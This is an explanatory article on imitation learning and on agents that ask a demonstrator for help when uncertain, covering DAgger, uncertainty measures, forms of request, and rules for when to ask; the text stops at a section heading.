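# Agents that ask for demonstrations when uncertain, and how the answers shift their training data

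## Why an agent trained on recorded demonstrations needs to ask for more

An agent that asks for demonstrations is a machine-learning system that can stop in the middle of a task, have a person or a stronger system show it what to do, and train on the answer. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model that operates software. The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from examples of someone else doing it. Agents that learn only from recordings are known to drift into situations that the recordings do not contain. Researchers call such a gap between the training data and the situations an agent meets in use distribution shift. Asking for help in those situations might fix the shift, but it could also move it elsewhere or add a new kind.

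### Learning to steer from recordings

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) used demonstrations from a human player to train a program to steer a kart around one track of the 3D racing game Super Tux Kart. The kart moves at a fixed speed. Five times a second, the program receives the game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and outputs a steering value between −1 and 1.

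The state is everything about the agent's situation at one step that affects what happens next. For the kart, that is its position and heading on the track. The program receives only an image of the state, though papers often don't distinguish the two. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action, here a steering value, from what it observes. An episode is one run of the task, and a lap takes about 1,000 steps. A reward is a number that scores a step, such as 1 for staying on the track and 0 for falling off; many papers use costs instead. The demonstrator here is the player, and a demonstration is a record of the player's actions and the states in which the player chose them.

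The most direct way to use such a record is to train a policy to do whatever the player did in each state. The record can also speed up reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error on a reward. The agent can start from the copied policy, or practise near the states the player visited and so skip much blind exploration. A learner can also infer a reward function that would explain the player's actions, then plan or train against it. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls this inverse optimal control; others call it inverse reinforcement learning.

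Copying actions from a fixed record is called behavioural cloning. It treats driving as ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of problem as labelling photographs. Given M recorded pairs of a state s and an action a, the learner looks for policy parameters θ that make the average loss small:

(1/M) Σ ℓ(a, f(s, θ))

Here f(s, θ) is the policy's output and ℓ measures how far that output is from the recorded action. For continuous actions such as steering, a common choice is the squared difference, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. The kart used a very simple policy, a weighted sum of the pixels' colour values plus a constant. Its weights minimised the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights.

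### Why the copy drifts

The copied policy drove badly. Bagnell reports three to four falls per lap, and more recorded driving never brought that number down to what a better method later achieved. He rules out the usual explanations. A linear policy was adequate for the task, and the learner had not just memorised its examples. Its error on recorded driving it had not trained on was close to its training error, so by the usual tests of supervised learning it had learned to steer.

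Those tests leave out the effect of the policy's output on its next input. Mislabeling a photograph doesn't change which photograph a program receives next, but a kart that steers slightly wrong receives its next image, a fifth of a second later, from slightly nearer the edge. The player rarely drove there, so the record has few examples of what to do, and the next error becomes more likely. That error takes the kart further out, where the record has even fewer examples, a process called compounding error.

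The underlying problem is covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the frequency of states changes but the right action in each state stays the same. The player would know how to steer back from the edge, but never had to do it while being recorded. According to Ross and colleagues, more data of the same sort did not help because most of the recorded laps were very similar, and the program could not learn from any of them how to recover from its own mistakes.

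The gap takes a simpler form in their second game, Super Mario Bros., where a character runs and jumps through a stage. The demonstrator was a planning algorithm with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes failed to jump in time, which left Mario pressed against the obstacle. He often stayed there, in a position the planner had never been in.

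The first error can have an ordinary cause. Santana lists several, including a network too small to represent the demonstrator's rule, a finite set of recordings, noisy sensors, delays in the controls and randomness in the environment. Human demonstrators also overshoot turns and hesitate, and an agent that copies them faithfully does the same. Engineers can reduce each of these sources of error but can hardly remove them all, so it matters how much damage a small error rate can do.

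### How much one error can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm from a policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator at a fraction ε of the steps in the demonstrator's own episodes, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over an episode of T steps, the policy's total loss can then exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε.

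Until its first mistake, the agent is only in states that the demonstrator would also have reached, so the measured error rate ε applies. The chance that it makes a mistake within T steps is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake, the measured rate no longer applies, because it came from states that the agent may never see again. In the worst case, the agent is wrong at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. Multiplying the chance of a first mistake by the maximum number of errors that could follow gives Tε × T.

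If a task has T = 100 steps and the agent errs with probability ε = 0.001 at each step on the demonstrator's path, it leaves that path with probability at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. It can then make at most 100 mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 10. If errors did not compound, the bound would be 0.1.

A policy can reach the bound of ten mistakes. Suppose it errs with probability 0.1 at the first of 100 steps and never errs again on the demonstrator's path, so its average error rate is still 0.001. If it can't recover from that first error, every later step is also a mistake, and the expected total is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the same errors were spread evenly over the episode, the total would be about 5, because later errors leave fewer steps to spoil. On a lap of 1,000 steps, the bound for the same error rate is 1,000 mistakes, or one per step, so it guarantees nothing for a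 policy that agrees with the player 99.9% of the time.

In real tasks, mistakes usually do less damage than the quadratic bound allows. Bagnell suggests reading T as the number of steps over which one mistake can keep doing harm, rather than the number of decisions in the episode. A car that drifts within a wide lane may come back by itself within seconds. The quadratic bound describes what can happen when neither the task nor the training data help the agent recover.

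### DAgger: labels for the states the agent reaches

An agent that trains on one set of states but acts in another can be improved by training it on the states it will act in. In the simplest version, the learner trains a separate policy for every time step. The first policy learns from the demonstrator's first action. That policy then takes the first step, the demonstrator chooses the second action from the resulting state, and the second policy learns from that choice. Each policy is therefore used on the same kind of states it was trained on, and the expected number of mistakes falls back to about Tε. The drawback is the number of policies, since a kart lap of a thousand steps would need a thousand of them, trained one after another.

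DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets a similar effect with a single policy. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the record by behavioural cloning.
2. The current policy controls the agent for one or more episodes, and the system stores every state the agent reaches.
3. The demonstrator supplies, for each stored state, the action they would have taken in it. The agent does not execute these actions; they serve only as labels.
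4. The learner adds the newly labelled states to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. The learner trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the kart drifts to the edge, the player labels that image with a hard turn back towards the middle, so the next policy's training data includes a recovery. Keeping the old data preserves the policy's ability to drive down the centre.

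The demonstrator can optionally control a random share of the steps during step 2, with the share shrinking each round. This helped modestly in the Mario game. Early policies spent many steps stuck at one obstacle, collecting thousands of near-identical states, and a demonstrator who sometimes took over got Mario moving again. When the demonstrator's share halved each round, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, compared with 2,980 without this option. Stages were roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

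On the kart track, Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 labels per lap. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. Behavioural cloning with a comparable number of labels did not improve. Since both methods used the same linear policy, the difference must come from which states the player labelled. In the third test, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its own guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. It read 83.6% of characters correctly when trained with the correct previous letter always given, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The agent influences only a small part of its input in that task, so its mistakes can cause less drift.

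### What the guarantee promises, and on what conditions

Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies that DAgger has produced does well on the states that this same policy reaches. Its average loss there is at most ε_N plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. The quantity ε_N is the loss of the best single policy that anyone could have picked in hindsight for all the states collected over N rounds. The change from behavioural cloning is in where the error is measured. An error rate of 0.001 on the agent's own states means about 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps, with no second factor of T. (The proof assumes unlimited episodes in each round. With a few per round, the number of rounds in their bound grows with T², although the kart needed nothing like that.)

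The proof assumes a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, even though each round brings different states. Retraining on all past data has this property when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), as it is for the kart's linear policy. Other methods also qualify, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that practitioners with large datasets often use gradient descent, which adjusts the policy a little with each new batch. Bagnell acknowledges that deep neural networks do not formally have the no-regret property, but says DAgger works remarkably well with many learners that lack it.

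DAgger's guarantee also requires a low ε_N, which DAgger cannot produce. The learner must be able to represent a policy that matches the demonstrator across all the states that the successive policies visit. According to Bagnell, either one of the rounds produces a policy that makes about Tε mistakes, or the supervised problem becomes too hard to solve to accuracy ε. The second outcome is a real possibility when the demonstrator relies on information that the agent cannot observe, as the Mario planner did.

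An agent that usually agrees with the demonstrator can also still do the task badly. Ross and colleagues relate agreement to performance through a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. The extra cost over an episode is then about uTε. If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. The kart game limited the harm from falling off the track by putting the kart back in the middle of it.

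The same dependence appears when the bounds are expressed in recorded episodes instead of error rates. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compares the standard results for rewards of up to 1 per step. With n episodes, the regret of behavioural cloning, or the reward it loses compared with the demonstrator, scales as T²/n. DAgger's regret scales as μT/n, where μ is the counterpart of u, so its advantage disappears when μ equals T. The paper also shows that behavioural cloning with a different loss can close much of the gap under certain assumptions about the policies, so the quadratic scaling comes from a particular analysis and is not inherent to recorded data.

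Finally, the agent must be able to repeat its episodes, because it learns what to do at the edge by going there, often more than once. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that the earlier formal results all assume an environment that restarts. They compare a driver who gets a new car after every crash with one who has only one car.

How much DAgger helps depends on the task and the demonstrator. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians by imitating optimisation programs. DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the demonstrating program had data on future arrivals, which the policy could not have. When the program lacked that data, a single round of behavioural cloning generalised well. This is only one scheduling problem,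 but it is a reason not to assume that every cloned policy drifts into situations its demonstrations don't cover.

### The price of labelling everything

DAgger requires a label for every state the agent visits. At five labels a second, the fifteen laps that made the kart safe required about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of a person steering a kart that does not respond to the wheel. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labels in each of 20 rounds. A planning algorithm supplied those, but a person working at the same speed would have needed over five and a half hours. Both are toy games with short episodes. The burden is much greater when the demonstrator is a surgeon, or an optimisation program that takes minutes per label.

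Most of those labels are also of little use. Once the kart can hold the middle of a straight, it gains almost nothing from the player's thousandth label telling it to go straight, while a single label at the edge of the track may prevent a fall. So it makes sense for the agent to ask only where the answer is likely to matter. For example, *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) had the agent ask only where several versions of its policy disagreed, and matched DAgger's performance on two simulated control tasks with fewer requests. Such an agent needs a way to measure its own uncertainty, and the kind of uncertainty it measures matters a good deal.

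### Uncertainty that an answer can remove

Suppose the kart reaches the left edge of the track for the first time. The policy has no data there, and five policies trained on the same laps from different random initial weights might give five different steering values. The player, asked once or twice, steers hard right each time. The policies' disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and can be reduced with more demonstrations.

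Now suppose a wide track has a pillar in the middle. The player passes it on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and either is fine. Even after a thousand demonstrations, the learner cannot predict which side the player will choose next. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data does not remove. It is a problem for plain DAgger, which, as Santana notes, commonly assumes that the demonstrator has one unambiguous action per state. A policy that minimises squared error would average the left and right turns and drive into the pillar.

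A prediction alone does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. Suppose two models of the player both put the chance of going left at 50%. Their average is 50%, but it would also be 50% if one model were certain of left and the other certain of right. The models disagree only in the second case, where an answer will show that one of them is wrong. An agent that asks whenever its averaged prediction is close to even would ask at the pillar on every lap, forever.

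Cohen and colleagues simulate a demonstrator who is random by design, a travel agent recommending restaurants to three clients who like variety. Four yes-or-no features describe each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and she says yes to each feature with a probability of one third, two thirds or one, depending on the client. The learner starts with about half a million candidate models of her behaviour and asks for a demonstration when the plausible ones differ in their predictions. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, it made about 487 requests on average. The travel agent was as unpredictable at the end as at the start, but the learner had learned her probabilities, so further answers would have told it very little.

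### The loop

Adding a test for uncertainty to DAgger's labelling step gives the basic procedure of an agent that asks:

1. The agent acts. Its current policy picks an action in each state it reaches.
2. The agent judges its uncertainty. An asking rule tests at each step whether to bring in the demonstrator. In DAgger the answer is always yes.
3. The agent asks. It makes a request, which may be for one action, for a takeover in which the demonstrator controls the agent for a stretch of steps, or for a demonstration of the whole task. The share of steps or episodes with a request is the ask rate.
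4. The agent receives the answer and stores it, together with the states it belongs to, as requested data.
5. The learner retrains the policy on the requested data, usually along with the older demonstrations. The new policy then acts in step 1, where it reaches different states from the last one and is uncertain in different places.

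## Deciding what to ask for

An agent that consults a demonstrator must choose what to ask. In DAgger, the agent always asks what the demonstrator would do in a state it has reached. An agent can also ask a person to approve a plan, to demonstrate the whole task from a particular starting point, or to judge a situation that has never occurred. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) treats active learning, in which a learner chooses its own training data, as a trade-off in which the best strategy gives the most accurate model using the fewest resources. For an agent that asks, those resources are mostly a person's time and attention.

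### The forms a request can take

The smallest request is for one action in one state. It gives the agent one labelled example and may take the demonstrator only a few seconds. But the demonstrator has to make sense of a situation they did not create, often without seeing what led up to it.

Approving a plan can be easier than producing one. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), a robot showed the demonstrator its plan whenever it was uncertain. In one test, a robot arm inserted coloured bolts into a model engine on command, and an interface displayed where it planned to pick and place them. The demonstrator could approve the plan, which then became a demonstration, or reject it and supply the right one.

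Rejected plans were sometimes useful too. Suppose the command is to insert the red bolt at location 3, and the robot plans to insert the yellow bolt at location 5. The demonstrator can relabel the plan as a correct response to "insert the yellow bolt at location 5" and then supply the right plan for the red bolt, so one request produces two training examples.

In a 45-minute recording of the engine task, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average, relabelling one took 7.5, and supplying a new one took 7.0. Each plan also had about 33 seconds of overhead for issuing the command, computing the plan, moving the arm and resetting the workspace. An approval therefore took about 37 seconds in all, and a new demonstration about 40. Relabelling added only about 8 seconds, because the robot does not carry out the relabelled plan. So approving a plan instead of supplying a new one nearly halved the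 demonstrator's effort but hardly sped up data collection.

In simulated tabletop tasks, ASkDAgger needed far fewer new demonstrations than three other methods in which the robot asks for help when uncertain, and it performed at least as well. Its advantage was clearest on objects that were never named in the training commands. Luijkx and colleagues had placed some of those objects in the training scenes as distractors, so when the robot planned to pick one up by mistake, relabelling gave it a demonstration for that object. Relabelling helps in this way only when a wrong plan would be right for some other command. If approvals and relabellings take as much effort as new demonstrations, ASkDAgger required the most total effort of the methods compared. It also needs decisions slow enough for a person to review, so it would not work for steering a kart five times a second.

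A person who takes over can show the agent a complete recovery, but must be available at any moment. Hou and Eiben (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, argue that staying ready is tiring and leads to errors. They add that at each switch of control, someone must reset the task to a few moments earlier to give the demonstrator some context.

Hou and Eiben's alternative, EARLY, lets the agent finish its episode and then ask for a complete demonstration from a chosen starting state. The demonstrator can prepare and work without interruption. But a whole episode includes many steps that the agent may already handle well, and a skilled demonstrator may never enter the state that gave the agent trouble. The agent also practises by reinforcement learning, so it does not rely only on demonstrations to learn how to recover.

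A person can also judge behaviour that no agent has carried out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, trained a model of how an environment responds to actions and used it to generate imagined sequences of states. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and can therefore identify bad outcomes without anyone having to cause them. The labels train a reward model that the agent later uses to plan.

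In a two-dimensional navigation task with simulated users, Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, produced an agent that never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with methods adapted from earlier work failed 75% of the time. However, the environment model was learned from random actions in the training environment, which could be dangerous with a physical robot. They note that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random actions.

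Finally, an agent may be able to choose the angle from which it watches a demonstration. In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Klein, Singla and Weinberger (2023) give the example of a kitchen robot learning to chop vegetables. A side view shows how the knife moves, and a front view shows where the fingers are. They prove that matching the demonstrator in every view can be enough when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the views together capture all of them, but that it can fail completely with more complicated rewards. For instance, if safety depends on the fingers being back when the knife comes down, separate recordings of the knife and the fingers may never show that the two movements go together.

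### What an answer is worth: the coffee robot and the vase

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on the surface. Breaking it could be bad, good or neutral, and the robot's training data is compatible with all three. Suppose the robot treats them as equally likely and can ask for one more demonstration.

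Information theory gives a way to compare the possible requests. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable something is: a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The expected information gain of a request is the entropy of the answer, minus the entropy that would remain if the robot already knew which hypothesis h was true:

I = H(answer) − Σ P(h) H(answer | h)

The second term removes the part of the answer that is just the demonstrator's own randomness.

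Demonstrations without a vase look the same under all three hypotheses, so any number of them gives 0 bits. If the vase stands in the way, a demonstrator who thinks breaking it is bad always goes around it, one who thinks it is good always breaks it, and one who doesn't care breaks it half the time. The overall chance of a breakage is (0 + 1 + ½)/3 = ½, so the answer has 1 bit of entropy. It would still have 1 bit under the neutral hypothesis, which has probability ⅓, and none under the other two. The information gain is therefore 1 − ⅓, or about 0.67 bits.

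The robot started with log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty, so one demonstration cannot remove all of it. If the demonstrator breaks the vase, "bad" is ruled out, "good" rises to ⅔ and "neutral" stays at ⅓. A second demonstration with a vase would then be expected to provide only about 0.32 bits of information.

The same calculation applies to other forms of request, if the person answers honestly and approves any plan that does no harm:

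| Request | Possible answers | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration without a vase | Makes coffee as usual | 0 bits |
| Demonstration with a vase in the way | Breaks it or goes around it | 0.67 bits |
| Approval of a plan that breaks the vase | Approve or reject | 0.92 bits |
| Label for an imagined breakage | Good, unsafe or neutral | 1.58 bits |

The label resolves all the uncertainty because it addresses the vase directly, whereas a demonstration leaves the robot to infer the person's reasons. But these figures only measure information about one question. A demonstration might also teach the robot how to carry a cup around a vase, which a label does not.

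### Uncertainty, disagreement and risk of loss

The simplest rule is to ask wherever the agent is least certain what to do. Lopes and colleagues proposed a version of this for inverse reinforcement learning in 2009. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes their version as asking for demonstrations in the states where the action is hardest to predict from the policies that fit the data.

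Raw uncertainty would keep the robot asking an owner who doesn't care about the vase, just as it would keep the kart asking at the pillar. Disagreement among candidate models avoids this. To measure it, Reddy and colleagues train a group of neural networks and take the average distance between each network's prediction pᵢ and the group's mean prediction p̄:

(1/m) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here m is the number of networks, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose three models of the vase owner put the chance of a breakage at 0, 1 and ½. Their mean is ½, and their divergences from it are 1, 1 and 0 bits, which average 0.67, the same as the information gain calculated above. The two quantities are always equal if each model counts as an equally likely hypothesis, so disagreement is a practical estimate of information gain,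 provided that the models cover the real possibilities.

Neither criterion accounts for how bad a mistake would be. Suppose breaking the vase loses 100 points if it is bad, earns 1 point if it is good, and makes no difference if it is neutral. A robot that plans to go around the vase can miss out on at most 1 point, while one that plans to push through it could lose 100. The information gain is the same for both robots, but only the second urgently needs to ask.

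Brown and colleagues built this difference into their criterion, which they call ActiveVaR:

1. The learner samples many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations so far, favouring those that explain them better.
2. It computes the best policy for the most probable reward function. This is what the robot would do if it stopped asking.
3. For each state and each sampled reward function, it calculates how much reward this policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward function.
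4. It takes a high percentile of the losses at each state, such as the 95th. This is the state's value at risk.
5. It asks the demonstrator for an action in the state with the highest value at risk, updates its beliefs and repeats. It stops when the highest value falls below a chosen limit.

A small grid of coloured cells shows how ActiveVaR differs from a method that chooses its requests by uncertainty alone. After one demonstration, both methods make the same first request. The uncertainty-based method then asks about another state next to a blue cell. The robot cannot avoid blue from any of the rightmost states, so the answer would change little. ActiveVaR instead asks about a state next to a yellow cell, where the robot has a choice. In larger random grids, ActiveVaR quickly reduced the learned policy's loss of reward.

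Calculating information gain directly can still teach the robot more per request, but it can take too long when a person is waiting to answer. Brown and colleagues also tested requests in which the robot acts out a path and a person marks the good and bad parts. On an 8-by-8 grid, the robot learned more per request with an earlier method based on information gain than with ActiveVaR, but that method took about 866 seconds to choose each request, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

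Value at risk can also miss rare but severe losses. If the robot assigns a 4% chance to breaking the vase being bad and a 96% chance to it being neutral, 96% of its sampled losses are zero, so the 95th percentile is zero too, however valuable the vase. A designer who worries about rare disasters would need a higher percentile or a criterion that counts the size of the worst losses. The method also needs a planner and a model of how actions change the state, which are easier to obtain for a grid than for a kitchen.

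### Why choosing states freely backfires

Each of these criteria scores possible requests, so the designers must also decide which states to score. A program that learns to label photographs can choose from a collection of real photographs, but an imitation learner has no similar collection of states. The relevant states are those the demonstrator would reach, and the direct way to find them is to have the demonstrator perform the task, which is the effort that selective requests are meant to save.

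If the learner treats all conceivable states as equally likely, it tends to ask about useless ones. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) gives the example of a bicycle that is already falling and can't recover. The learner may be very uncertain what to do there, but no action would help, so the answer teaches it nothing about riding. People also soon tire of answering such questions.

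Their method, RAIL, gets its candidate states by running the learner's own policy in a simulator. It resembles the version of DAgger that trains one policy per time step, but uses a single policy for the whole episode. Every policy begins in the same starting states, so one round of training gets the first action mostly right. In the next round, the simulated episodes therefore mostly reach the states the demonstrator would reach at the second step, and so on. After T rounds, the policy mostly agrees with the demonstrator over all T steps.

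The guarantee is looser than the one for behavioural cloning, since with an error rate of at most ε in each round, the policy can lose up to T³ε in reward, compared with T²ε. RAIL can still need fewer labels, because a learner that chooses its examples can sometimes reach error rate ε with a number of labels that grows with log(1/ε), while a passive learner needs a number proportional to 1/ε. For an episode of 100 steps and a total loss of at most 1, RAIL would then need about 14 labels and behavioural cloning 10,000, ignoring constants and a factor of T that both methods share. The logarithmic growth requires that the learner can represent the demonstrator's rule exactly.

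The practical version makes one request per round. It trains five policies on random resamples of the answers so far, runs each in the simulator and pools the states they reach. It then scores each state by multiplying how common similar states are in the pool by how much the policies disagree about the action. An unusual state is chosen only if the policies disagree a lot, and a familiar state scores zero if all five agree.

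Judah and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a moving cart. They let each episode continue after the pole had fallen or the cart had left the track, so there were many useless states to ask about. RAIL reached the best possible performance after 30 to 35 requests. Labelling states along the demonstrator's path took about 100 requests to get close. A learner that chose among all states using disagreement alone did badly because it kept asking about useless ones. Results on the bicycle task were similar, and learners that chose among all states did especially poorly there.

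The quality of RAIL's candidate states depends on its policies. If all five policies crash immediately, most of the candidate pool consists of crashes, although asking one question at a time lets the pool improve quickly. The demonstrators in the cart and bicycle experiments were hand-written programs, which can answer a question about an isolated state without any context.

ReQueST makes a similar compromise for imagined behaviour. It looks for the sequence of states τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J(τ) measures how useful a label would be, p(τ) is the sequence's probability under the environment model, and λ sets the balance. With λ at zero, the method can produce sequences that make no sense to the user and would never occur in practice, while with a very large λ it produces only ordinary behaviour.

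EARLY avoids impossible states by choosing only among starting states that the environment has recently produced. After each practice episode, it scores the agent's uncertainty by the average size of the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward for a step, and Q is the agent's prediction, before and after that step, of the total reward still to come. A large δ means that the prediction changed a lot once the agent saw what happened. If the latest episode scores among the highest in the recent history and the budget of demonstrations is not used up, the agent asks for a demonstration from the starting state with the highest score in that history, which need not be the latest one. But chance events also change predictions, so the agent could keep requesting demonstrations from a starting state with unpredictable outcomes after it has learned all it can about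 that state.

### Separating a cause from its correlate

Some of the most useful requests are for demonstrations that separate two things that always occurred together in the training data. Plaut discusses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" are equally likely to be the intended goal, another demonstration in an ordinary level gives 0 bits of information about which is right, while one with the coin elsewhere gives 1 bit.

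Imitation learners can make a related mistake called causal confusion, in which the policy responds to something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what caused the action. Suppose a demonstrator holds down a coffee grinder's button because the filter is empty, and a lamp comes on just after the press and stays on while the button is held. The lamp is already lit in nearly every recorded step with the button down, so a policy that presses the button whenever the lamp is lit would predict the recordings almost perfectly, but it would never start the grinder.

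DAgger would probably correct the grinder policy, because the robot would end up in front of an empty filter with the lamp off. The demonstrator would label that state "press", and a policy that relies on the lamp would no longer fit the data. But DAgger cannot fix CoinRun this way, because nothing the agent does in the training levels moves the coin away from the wall. Someone has to build or imagine a level where the coin and the wall are apart.

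Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether a person cares about something at all. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) presents a method for a robot that carries a coffee cup past a laptop. If the demonstrator's distance from the laptop varies a lot, they may not care about it or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The model gives each feature i, such as distance to the laptop, a weight θᵢ for how much the person values it and a weight βᵢ for how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so when βᵢ is close to zero, any value of θᵢ fits the data equally well.

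The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the demonstrator had been controlling them. It does this by comparing each feature's variance with the variance in simulated behaviour that does or doesn't take the feature into account. Before the robot asks anything, a language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as a nearby apple. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In training, it gives the named feature a high attention weight in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old.

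Merker and colleagues tested this form of request with twelve people and a physical robot arm. Naming the feature improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Requests without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and requests that first showed the robot's current behaviour by 0.016. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing how to weight the answers. Without the special weights, the demonstrations given after the feature was named also made the reward function worse, by 0.017. With the weights applied to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

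The researchers had also told the participants to care about all four features, including the laptop, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method detects real indifference. A person who doesn't mind where the cup goes might start avoiding the laptop just because the robot mentioned it.

Requests that separate a cause from its correlate are hard for an agent to find by itself. The two almost always occur together in the training data, so states with one but not the other look improbable. RAIL's weighting by how common a state is and a large λ in ReQueST both make the agent less likely to ask about such states. Reddy and colleagues accept some improbability because two people with different moral views may agree about every ordinary situation, and only an unlikely dilemma will show which view the agent should learn.

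The agent must also have both explanations among its candidates. If every network in the group has learned to run to the wall, their predictions would match, and neither disagreement nor information gain would favour asking about a level with the coin elsewhere. ReQueST partly addresses such confident mistakes by also showing the user the behaviour the model rates highest, the behaviour it rates lowest, and behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled. Even then, running to the wall in an ordinary level would collect the coin, so the user would have no reason to object.

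## Deciding when to ask

An agent must decide when to ask as well as what to ask for. At each step, its asking rule turns the current observation into a score, and the agent makes a request if the score is above a threshold. The score may be low just before a crash or high where the agent needs no help, and a threshold that led to a few requests an hour on one track may lead to hundreds on another. Researchers worked out most of the basic rules between 2016 and 2021, on small networks and mostly in simulation. The numerical results from that period are now mainly of historical interest, but current systems still build on the same ideas.

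### Probabilities and disagreement

The simplest score comes from the policy's output. Suppose the kart policy chose between left, straight and right, and gave each a probability. The agent could ask whenever the highest probability is below 0.8, or whenever the entropy is above a chosen threshold. Entropy is about 0.57 bits for probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and rises to about 1.58 bits when all three are equal.

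At the pillar, where left and right are equally good, an agent using either test would keep asking on every lap. The opposite failure, not asking when it needs help, is more dangerous. Training a network on images from the middle of the track doesn't teach it to spread its probabilities on images from the edge, so it may give "straight" a probability of 0.99 there. Many robot policies, including the kart's, also output a single number with no probability attached.

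Training several policies gives such an agent a score. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used the variance of the outputs of a group of neural networks, an ensemble, and called it doubt. Here are five steering outputs in four invented situations:

| Situation | Five outputs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gentle bend | 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.0002 |
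| Unfamiliar edge | −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Edge where the right action is −0.8 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| Pillar, with either side correct | −0.62, −0.60, −0.58, 0.59, 0.61 | −0.12 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the agent drives through the bend without asking and asks at the unfamiliar edge, although the average steering value is almost the same in both places. At the other edge, all five networks make the same mistake, so the variance is as low as on the bend and the agent doesn't ask. Networks trained on the same recordings can easily share an error, and this kind of test can miss a misgeneralised goal for the same reason. The agent also asks at the pillar, where the variance is highest, though it has nothing left to learn there.

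The outputs at the pillar assume networks that can represent both the left and right routes, which can lead to needless requests. Simple networks that average the two routes would produce similar outputs, so the kart would crash into the pillar without asking for a demonstration.

EnsembleDAgger combines doubt with a second test, which lets the policy act only if its action is close to the demonstrator's. That test needs the demonstrator's answer before the agent can decide whether to act, so it can't reduce a person's work. In the experiments, a program labelled every step, so the ask rate was 100% and the rule only decided whether the policy or the demonstrator controlled the robot.

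Menda and colleagues compared the two tests on a simulated pendulum, with each test letting the policy act in the same share of states. The doubt test let the policy act only near labelled states. Comparing actions also let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where it agreed with the demonstrator by chance. On a simulated running robot, the doubt test produced a better policy with the same loss of performance during training.

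Treating an agent's doubt as a sign of danger assumes that the demonstrator stays away from danger, so that unfamiliar states are also the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails in bottlenecks, where the demonstrator must often pass close to danger to finish the task. They also assume that the demonstrator mostly acts one way in each state, and they give no method for choosing the thresholds.

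### Predicting mistakes and failures

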